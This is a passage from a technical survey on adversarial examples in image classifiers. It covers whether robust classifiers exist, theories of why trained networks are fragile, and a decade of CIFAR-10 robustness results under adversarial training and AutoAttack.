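Yang and colleagues showed that networks can at least represent such a classifier. When they trained three networks on the test images, robust accuracy on those images reached 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network that had not seen the test images resisted their ten-step attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images. They attribute this gap to training methods that fail to carry robustness over to new images.

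But better methods might not be enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there are families of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple method learns to classify unaltered inputs without error. Yet every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes problems in which no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find the robust classifier, even with sufficient data. These are constructed problems, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble them. Still, they show that well-separated classes don't guarantee a learnable robust classifier.

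### Measuring how much space a class takes up

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues were the first to estimate the localization of real images, and they did so at several resolutions. They took three collections of large pictures and shrank every picture to several sizes, because comparing small digits with large photographs would have mixed up the effect of size with that of subject. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, to be classified by which of ten image generators made them.

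To estimate the volume of a class, the researchers drew a box around all of its images. They aligned the edges with the directions in which the images vary, from the most to the least, so that the box would fit tightly. If the box has volume V in n dimensions, the localization rate is

λ = −ln(V) / n

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^−λ, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. If the rate λ is zero, the box is as large as the cube of all images.

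A class of 300 photographs is far too small for this, because 300 images in 3,072 dimensions span a shape with no volume, just as three points in a room span only a flat triangle. The researchers therefore made 100 versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, zooming, filtering and compressing it, which gave them at least 30,000 images per class. Even so, they had to stop at 96 by 96 pixels, which is 27,648 dimensions.

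| Collection | Average class, 32 by 32 | Average class, 96 by 96 | All classes together, 32 by 32 | All classes together, 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box falls from 0.45 to 0.05 as the resolution rises. At 32 by 32 pixels, a box with the average rate already has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷.

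The last two columns show that most of the localization has little to do with the classes. A box around the whole collection is also tiny, probably because neighbouring pixels in any photograph are very similar, and more so at finer resolutions. A class takes up only a small part of its collection's box, but these rates don't measure how far it is from the other classes.

The exact rates are doubtful because they depend on the altered copies. All the variation within a class of seeds comes from 300 originals, and a new photograph could easily fall outside the box. Filtering and compression remove fine detail, which makes the box flatter. A sample with barely more images than dimensions also looks flatter than its class. With 30,000 independent images and bell-curve variation, this effect alone would raise the rate by about 0.4 between the smallest and largest size, whereas the average for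 VegSeed rose by 2.1. The altered copies are not independent, so the true distortion is probably larger. The researchers describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

### What is left of the cube theorem

With these rates one can check whether the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to such images. Write m for the mean squared change per pixel value, which is ε²/n. If a class lies inside a box with rate λ, its peak density is at least e to the power λn. The share of images for which the theorem guarantees an error or an adversarial example is then at most

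1 − exp(−n(πm − λ)) / (2π√(nm))

In thousands of dimensions this is negative until πm is almost equal to λ. At a rate of 0.80, m has to exceed about 0.25, which is a typical change of half the pixel range. With that budget, an attacker could turn any picture uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. At a rate of 2.91, m has to exceed about 0.93.

Successful attacks are far smaller. In the same study, a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less was usually enough, and the most resistant network required 0.0007.

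This conclusion is much more reliable than the estimated rates, because no plausible error in them could overturn it. For the theorem to guarantee anything at a mean squared change of 0.0007, the localization rate would have to be below about 0.002, which means the typical side of the box would have to cover 99.8% of the pixel range. Even images that only avoid the brightest tenth of the range have a rate of 0.105.

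The failure of the theorem doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. The classes must also be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the conditions of Pal and colleagues give no way to find or measure the regions, and derive versions that can be calculated when each class follows a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution. The raw pixels of photographs don't follow such distributions, so they apply the method to the output of a pretrained network, where the classes come closer to doing so.

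### Attacks on 192 networks

Since theory could not settle the question, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked actual networks. They used pictures 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side and four network designs. Three were standard image networks, and the fourth added a small classifier to CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI had trained on captioned pictures from the web. They trained each design in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with compression of the incoming pictures, and with a noise filter. They did this for every picture size in each of three collections, which made 192 networks.

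For each picture that a network classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would fool it. They recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool the network on 90% of these pictures. The table gives the result for the most resistant network at each size, converted to a typical (root-mean-square) change on the 255-step scale of an image file.

| Collection | 64 by 64 | 400 by 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
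|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.5 steps | 22-fold |

Defences made classifiers harder to fool, but the classifiers still became easier to fool as images got larger. On Food-30, adversarial training multiplied the mean squared change needed to fool ResNet-50, a standard design, by 23 at the smallest image size and by 33 at the largest. The change needed to fool the defended version still fell by more than four-fifths between those sizes. All 16 combinations of design and treatment on Food-30 became easier to fool with every increase in image size.

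Forcing a particular wrong label was only a little harder than causing any wrong label. Against the most resistant networks, it required on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change, and this change was also smaller for larger pictures.

"Easier" here means that each pixel value has to change less. The total L2 length of the attack on the most resistant VegSeed network rose from about 2.9 to 4.6, but a picture with 39 times as many values has an L2 norm about six times as large. The attack therefore became smaller relative to the picture.

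### Geometry, data or networks

The two findings are at odds if geometry is supposed to explain the attacks. With larger pictures, the classes occupy a smaller part of the cube, so the concentration theorems guarantee less, yet the networks became easier to fool.

A large picture does not by itself force a classifier to be as fragile as the VegSeed networks were, which strengthens the case that the networks are at fault. The most resistant VegSeed network for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels could classify pictures of 256 by 256 if each 4 by 4 block of pixels were first averaged into one. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so apart from small differences in how the study shrank its pictures, this combination should resist changes of about 0.0007. That is nine times as much as the best network trained directly on the larger pictures. The combination might lose some accuracy on unaltered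 pictures, because fine detail helps to tell seeds apart.

Shafahi and colleagues had used the same construction in their argument about enlarged digits, and they also attacked networks trained on such digits. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which the researchers attributed to weak training. After adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool the networks doubled each time the digits' width doubled, as the theory predicts for the best possible classifiers. Adversarial training didn't have this effect in the 2026 study, perhaps because real photographs, unlike enlarged digits, gain detail at higher resolution.

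The data may still be partly responsible. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly as many dimensions and the same number of classes, ten. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that more varied images are harder for any classifier to protect. In the 2026 study, the fall was steepest for ResynthDB, where the ten generators can leave only faint traces in their pictures. Classes that differ only in such traces may be very close together, even if each takes up little volume.

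Localization does not rule out every geometric argument either. A sheet of paper takes up almost no volume in a room, but a drawing can cover the whole sheet. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues about smooth image generators concerns distances along such a sheet, so it could hold for photographs even if they fill almost none of the cube.

The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so they had the same number of inputs at every resolution. They still became easier to fool as the original pictures grew. Some of the trend may come from the extra freedom that a larger picture gives the attacker, rather than from networks having more inputs.

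Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the size of the pictures across four existing classifier designs, so they leave open whether the weakness comes from how high-dimensional geometry interacts with real images or from the architecture of neural networks. A robust classifier for these pictures may exist, but none of the 192 they attacked was robust.

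## Why the networks people build and train have blind spots

If a robust classifier for photographs is possible, the geometry of images can't fully explain why networks are so easy to fool. The oldest alternative explanation is that a network adds up a great many small effects, and an attacker can make them all push its output in the same direction.

### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds the products. The sign of the total decides between two labels. Photo classifiers often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 numbers. Suppose all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may change every number by ε. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others, every change raises the total, and together they raise it by 150,528 × εm. Random noise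 that adds or subtracts ε at each number mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by √150,528 × εm, or about 388 × εm. The attacker's change moves the total about 388 times as far as the noise does.

Whether this changes the label depends on how far the total was from zero. If the numbers in an image varied independently by about a quarter of the pixel range, the total would typically lie about 388 × 0.25m from its average. A designed change of 0.25/388, or 0.0006, per number would cancel that, and this is about one-sixth of the smallest step an image file can store. If instead all the weights are positive, the total measures overall brightness. An image that is brighter than the dividing line by a quarter of the range then keeps its label until the attacker lowers every number by a quarter of the range. So having many inputs makes a linear classifier fragile only if the classifier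 relies on differences that are small compared with what an attacker can change.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made the linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They proposed that it applies to neural networks too, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The ReLU, for example, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

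They tested the idea with a one-step version of the usual attack, which moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Against a linear classifier with two labels, no other change within the L-infinity limit raises the loss more. With ε at 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits easy for people to read, the step raised the error rate of a ten-label linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. Training the network on digits with random changes of 0.25 up or down at every pixel lowered its error rate under attack only to 86.2%, while training it on attacked digits lowered the rate to 17.9%.

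The argument may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it leads to, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, one change should fool many of them. When the neural network and a linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

A ReLU network is exactly linear only within regions where the same neurons are active. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its attacked version and found that it crosses many such regions, and that attack directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The crossings do rule out exact linearity, but the explanation only requires the slope to stay roughly the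 same along the attack. The number of regions crossed doesn't show whether it does, because the slope can change very little even across many regions.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks could be robust, but they saw a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. A network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate essentially any function, including a robust one, whereas a linear classifier cannot. The researchers tried a network of units that respond only near a stored pattern. The attack still fooled it on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Such units recognise little beyond what they have stored, and deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks still made many errors on their training set after training.

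### Networks with random weights

Engineers usually start training from random weights, so a theorem about random weights describes a network before it has learned anything. It also describes most of the weight settings the network could have. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies ReLU networks with random weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before and the sign of a single output gives the label. For any fixed input x of d numbers, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, an attack that follows the slope of the output changes the label within an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. When d is 150,528, 1/√d is about 1/388, the same factor as in the linear argument.

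The proof uses a scaling in which x has norm √d and typical signals in the network are about 1 in size. The output is then also about 1, and its slope is at least a constant that doesn't depend on d. A short step switches off few of the active neurons, so the slope stays steep along the way and the output soon reaches zero.

Unlike the theorems about spheres and cubes, this one holds for any set of inputs, including sets for which a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham consider those the interesting cases, since people seem to classify pictures without this weakness. They also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with each digit scaled to a norm of 28. A change of a few units made the network misclassify most of 1,000 digits.

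Later work relaxed the condition on the widths. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and two co-authors proved a similar theorem for two-layer networks in 2021, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They showed that the slope of such a network barely changes in a large region around x, so the network is almost linear there and one step along the slope is enough to fool it. This can fail if the number of layers grows as a power of the number of inputs, because a random network then has a fair chance of giving almost the same output everywhere, which makes it impossible to fool but also useless as a classifier.

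These theorems describe what happens as networks become very large. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ·ln w)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, w the width of the widest layer and C an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, equal widths and C = 1, that is more than 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons. The real threshold is surely far lower, and Montanari and Wu later removed the width condition. Still, the experiments are better evidence about networks of ordinary size than this theorem is.

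Most image classifiers have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a shorter proof that covers these networks. Random weights favour no direction, so applying the same rotation to the numbers at every position of the input is equivalent to drawing new weights. If each neuron's response to −z is the negative of its response to z, the rotated versions of an input divide evenly between the two labels. Concentration of measure, applied this time to the rotations, implies that almost every rotation is close to one that gives the other label, so a slight rotation changes the answer. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the rest of the network may have any depth and width. For ReLU networks, the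 theorem again requires a fixed depth.

The bound depends on d, the number of values the image has at each position. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), a change of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the image's norm is enough to produce an adversarial example. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, which makes the bound larger than the image's own norm. The theorem is more informative if the first layer reads separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which have 768 values each. About 98% of such random networks have an adversarial example within 43% of the image's norm, and closer if the patches are very different from each other. A change of that size is visible in an ordinary photograph, so the theorem doesn't explain adversarial changes that people can't see.

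More fundamentally, these theorems hold for most random networks, but not all. A random network can't tell cats from dogs, so training has to produce an unusual one, which the theorems may not cover. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

### Training that settles on a fragile solution

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that gradient descent can end at a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. Their example has d training inputs in d dimensions. Each input has a single nonzero number, √d, in a different position for each input, and half of the inputs belong to each class. A network with one neuron per input can classify them in two ways. The table shows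 both for d = 10,000, where every input has norm 100. The bias is a number that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before the ReLU.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the neuron for input x | 2x/d | x/d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Signal at its own input | 1 | 1 |
| Signal at any other input | −1 (off) | 0 (on the threshold) |
| Change that switches the label | at least 50 | 2.83 |

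In the robust network, a change smaller than 50 can affect only the one neuron that is already active. In the fragile network, the 5,000 neurons for the opposite class are all exactly at their thresholds. An attacker who adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 numbers that feed into these neurons raises each neuron's signal by 0.0004. Together, these increases shift the output by 2 against the correct class, from 1 to −1.

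Training favours the fragile network because its weights are smaller. With the usual loss functions, the loss keeps falling and the weights keep growing even after every training input has the right label. Earlier theorems show that the weights' proportions approach those of a network that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum sum of squared weights, given that every training input must have an output of at least 1 in the right direction. Such a network may not have the smallest possible sum. Vardi and colleagues prove that if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous, every network that meets these conditions is fragile. With m training inputs divided fairly evenly between the classes, a change of order √(d/m) is enough to switch the label.

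A single change, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from inputs of the other, fools the network on every training input. The change depends only on the data, so it also fools every other two-layer network that training could reach. This fits the observation that attacks transfer between networks. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights.

But the theorem applies only to small datasets, with at most about d/3 inputs if they are perpendicular and about √d if they are random. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random inputs, the network classified at least 92% of them with the smallest margin, and a single small change still fooled it on all of those. Networks of 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. The researchers trained these networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than engineers usually do.

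The 2022 theorem covers only the inputs a network was trained on. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs in d dimensions that fall into k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have norm √d and are nearly perpendicular. With about k·(ln d)² training examples, or about 65 per cluster when d is 3,072, a trained two-layer network of any width classifies almost all new inputs correctly. Yet a change of order √(d/k), which shrinks as the number of clusters grows, fools it on almost all of them, even though there is a robust network that withstands changes of √d/8.

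Frei and colleagues explain the weakness by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier that adds up the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other. Near each input, a robust network reacts only to changes in the direction of one cluster, but the linear classifier and the trained network react to the directions of all k clusters at once. If the clusters are tight, even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust, so neither the data nor the number of dimensions makes the weakness unavoidable. At realistic sizes, the theorem also needs tight clusters. With 3,072 dimensions and exactly perpendicular centres, its conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if points lie only about 1 from their centres and the centres are 78 apart.

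*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that after a finite number of gradient descent steps, every hidden neuron responds to a nearly equal mix of all the clusters in one class. For k clusters, the proof requires on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions, or about 10 billion for ten clusters. In a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions were enough to produce this averaging.

They also found a remedy for this type of data. If the training labels name the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent learns one cluster per neuron, and merging the answers into two classes afterwards gives a robust classifier. A fragile network could also fit the detailed labels perfectly, but here training settles on the robust solution. The researchers tried the same on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A network trained on all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-group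 task better than one trained on only the two group labels. Detailed labels can be only part of the answer for photographs, since the CIFAR-10 networks that attackers normally fool were trained on all ten.

All three papers study two-layer networks trained on unaltered examples. Adversarial training minimises a different loss, and the theorems don't cover networks trained that way.

### When robust learning takes too long

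A better training method might find the robust solution, but every such method may be too slow to run. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued against the second possibility and showed that the third can occur.

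Their result about data assumes that a robust classifier exists and belongs to a known list of candidates. The learner tests every candidate on attacked versions of the training examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so the number for 2³⁰⁷² candidates is roughly proportional to 3,072, but testing them all would take far too much computation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes problems that no learner can solve robustly from a given amount of data. The two results are compatible because the list of candidates for those problems can be arbitrarily long.

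Proving that every possible algorithm is slow is very difficult, so Bubeck and colleagues used a restricted model of learning. In this model, a statistical-query algorithm submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over all the data, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, the function could be the brightness of one pixel if the picture is labeled a cat, and zero otherwise. An algorithm with access to individual examples can imitate T such queries using about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries with an error of 0.01 take about 10 million examples. Most standard learning methods fit the model, including gradient descent, which uses only the average slope of the loss over many examples at each step.

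They then constructed a task with two classes in d dimensions. Its inputs have norms of order √d, and M and ε are any two positive numbers, so M can be large and ε tiny. The task has three properties:

- A fast algorithm can learn to classify unaltered inputs, and a simple linear classifier is enough.
- A number of examples that grows only as a power of d is enough to learn a classifier that withstands changes of size M, if computing time doesn't matter.
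- Any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that withstands changes of size ε, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

The task starts with a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions. Along a few randomly chosen directions, the bell curve is replaced by two well-separated distributions, one for each class, whose averages, variances and many higher moments match those of the bell curve. An algorithm that is given the directions can separate the classes robustly. If it has to find them using only averages computed from the data, it gets almost the same values whichever directions were chosen, so it has to search through an enormous number of them.

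Some algorithms fall outside the statistical-query model, such as the rule that copies the label of the nearest example. Bubeck and colleagues could not prove that these fail too, but they expect them to, because a new input's distances to the examples of the two classes have very similar distributions. In 2018, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involved systems of linear equations over finite number systems. A fast algorithm for the task Bubeck and colleagues studied would therefore have been very surprising.

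None of this shows that classifying photographs is hard in the same way. The theorem's task is hard because its designers deliberately matched the moments of the two classes, and there is no evidence that photographs of cats and dogs match like this. A system learning from photographs can also use captions, finer labels, video or knowledge of how objects look from different sides, while the learner in the theorem has only labelled inputs from one distribution. People learn to recognise objects, apparently quite robustly, though that doesn't show that a statistical-query algorithm could. The theorem does refute the general claim that a task must be easy to learn robustly if it is easy to learn and has a robust classifier.

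### Hidden patterns or crowded neurons

Two other explanations start from what image networks have learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, even in photographs the network wasn't trained on. Using these patterns improves accuracy, so a network trained only for accuracy will tend to use them. Some are so faint that a tiny change to the image can replace the pattern of one class with that of another.

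In their best-known experiment, they altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. The network might now classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, for example, while a person still saw a dog. They then labelled the photograph "cat" and trained a new network only on photographs mislabelled in this way. The new network classified unaltered test photographs, including those of cats, correctly much more often than chance. It could have learned to do this only from the small changes, so those changes must have contained something that is also present in real photographs of cats.

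Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how a network represents features. They assume that each feature it detects, such as fur or a curved edge, is a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This causes little trouble on ordinary images, where few features are present at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, so that their small effects on it add up.

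Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then approximately restore them. If the 100 directions all have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible, the largest shift that a small input change can cause in one restored feature, before the ReLU, is √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as large as it would be without overlap. This increase is modest for a single layer, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors build up from layer to layer.

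They trained 30 such networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. The rarer the features, the more of them a network packed in and the more vulnerable it became, except for one dip where features shared directions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron, and the average overlap in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

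Nobody can directly count the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. They used versions of ResNet18, a standard photo classifier, that had undergone adversarial training with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The more robust the version, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activity, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 features were active for unaltered photographs, 128 for photographs altered by a one-step attack, and 351 for photographs altered by a multi-step attack.

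The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Hidden predictive patterns | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weakness comes from | the photographs | too few neurons for the features |
| What an attack adds | a faint pattern of the wrong class | a little of many overlapping features |
| Why attacks transfer | networks learn the same patterns from the same kind of data | networks learn similar features with similar overlaps |
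| A network with room for every feature | still fragile | robust |
| What robustness costs | accuracy that came from the patterns | capacity to represent features |

The experiments so far are consistent with both accounts. Gorton and Lewis can't think of anything except reduced superposition that would make a robust network easier to rebuild. But if adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, as the older account suggests, the network has fewer features to represent, and superposition falls as a side effect. Superposition could also explain the result from the mislabelled dataset, because an attack that mixes small amounts of many real features could still teach a new network something about those features. Removing superposition from a real network without changing anything else would be the decisive test, but Gorton and Lewis say that no method for this exists.

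The theorems about two-layer networks show that those networks are fragile at any width, even with far more neurons than clusters, so fragility doesn't require a shortage of neurons. It also doesn't require faint patterns in the data. Each cluster centre is a strong pattern that only a large change can erase, but training creates a faint cue by adding many of these patterns together. Li and colleagues suspect that real networks do something similar, merging meaningful local features into a single predictive but fragile one. If so, the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found would be partly a product of training.

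### Architecture and training

Nobody has proved that every practical architecture is vulnerable, and taken literally the claim is probably false. An architecture is a family of networks, one for each setting of the weights. If a robust classifier for photographs exists, a large enough network can approximate it with some setting. Yang and colleagues came close to such a setting when they trained networks on the test images themselves. A proof would therefore have to cover an architecture together with a training method.

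For ordinary training, such proofs exist only for two-layer networks trained on well-separated artificial data. The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues also applies to adversarial training, because both methods rely on averages over examples, but it holds only for the task they constructed. No theorem covers a deep network trained on photographs, whether by ordinary or adversarial training.

The claim that the networks people build and train have blind spots is a generalisation from the ones that people have attacked. Attacks have worked on spam filters, support vector machines, networks of many designs, and all 192 networks in the study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. But the image networks are built from similar parts, and nearly all of them were trained by gradient descent on labelled or captioned pictures. The next network of this kind will therefore very likely have adversarial examples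 too, but these results are much weaker evidence about a classifier trained in a different way.

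## CIFAR-10: a decade of attempts at a robust classifier

Researchers who try to build a robust image classifier usually test it on CIFAR-10, so this collection gives the longest record of their progress. Its test set contains 10,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. In the standard test, the attacker can raise or lower each of a photograph's 3,072 values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (an L-infinity budget of 8/255). A good ordinary network correctly labels about 95% of the unaltered photographs and 0% under attack.

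### Training against an attacker

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from photographs attacked afresh at every step. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label of the training photograph x, f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output for the altered version, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the problem a white-box attacker usually solves. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average loss low even under the worst changes.

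Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with the same step-by-step attack used against finished networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common recipe, in which the attack starts from a small random change and takes ten steps, each shifting every pixel value by 2/255. The trainer then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked photograph.

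Ten moves of 2/255 can take a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, but they make each training step require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The leading version of adversarial training also penalizes the classifier for giving different answers to the original and attacked versions of a photograph, and it adds millions of synthetic images from image generators to the 50,000 real training photographs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats this method as the state of the art and uses up to 50 million synthetic images.

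Training with a single large move takes much less computation, but the network may learn to resist only that move. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A modified method in the same experiments avoided this collapse and reached 42% robust accuracy. It reached 62% and 76% with smaller budgets of 4/255 and 2/255, so a robust accuracy means little without its budget. Faster methods have since improved, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% at the full budget for a small network.

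### Defences that hid the slope

Many early defences tried to avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Some smoothed, compressed or rounded the image before classifying it, and others made the network's behaviour partly random. They often did well against the attacks their designers tried, because those attacks follow the slope of the loss and the defences had made the slope useless, an effect called gradient masking. Rounding, for example, turns a smooth slope into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow even though the adversarial examples still exist.

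An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the direction and restore it when testing the result. Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the slope over many runs. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports that such adapted attacks had defeated all the defences that relied on obscured slopes. In *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), several defences that process the image before classifying it had 0% robust accuracy under a strong standard attack, with either norm. Other researchers had already broken these defences in 2017 and 2018.

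*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests comparing a network's accuracy under a weak attack with its accuracy under a stronger one. If the network is truly robust, the stronger attack should not reduce its accuracy much further.

Defences that hide their slope from the attacker are still being published. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that does so deliberately, and reports a robust accuracy of 67.6% at a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the main public leaderboard average 46.7% at half that budget. When a defence that hides its slope scores so much higher than those that don't, it is wise to wait for an attack adapted to it before believing the score.

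### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the attacks follow the slope of the loss, as in adversarial training, but adjust the step size automatically. They begin with steps of twice the budget. At preset iterations, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and return to the best point. The third attack looks for a nearby point just across the decision boundary. The fourth makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. It doesn't use slopes, so gradient masking can't stop it.

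RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from outsiders who adapt an attack to a particular defence. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack's figures in a large study were more reliable than the originally published ones for almost every defence.

For adversarially trained networks, the scores seem close to the lowest that any known attack can achieve. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), adding a long series of attacks to a strong first one reduced one network's robust accuracy from 71.10% to 71.00% and another's from 67.75% to 67.57%.

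### The record and its cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust networks from RobustBench in July 2026. The best one on the standard CIFAR-10 test correctly classified 93.6% of the 10,000 photographs without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues built it in 2024 by suppressing small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. Nobody appears to have published a higher score under the standard AutoAttack since.

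Bunzel wanted to know how much clean accuracy classifiers lose in gaining this robustness. The table gives averages for the survey's four tests. CIFAR-100 has tiny photographs in 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below an ordinary network of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
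| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs. About half of the comparisons in that column are between networks with similar rather than identical designs, but on the main CIFAR-10 test the 41 comparisons with identical designs give almost the same loss, 7.9 points.

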